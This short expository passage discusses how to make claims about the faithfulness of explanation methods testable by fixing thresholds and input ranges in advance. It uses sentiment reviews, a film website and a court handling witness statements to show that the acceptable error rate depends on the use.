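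When faithfulness is graded, the claim that a method is "somewhat faithful" is compatible with almost any result. Authors can avoid this by stating a threshold and a range of inputs in advance, for example a difference of at least 0.20 on reviews without negation. A single counterexample still refutes a claim about every input, but not a claim about an average. The right threshold depends on the use. A film website could probably tolerate poor explanations of 60 reviews in 500, but a court using the same method on witness statements could not, because "did not" can decide a case.
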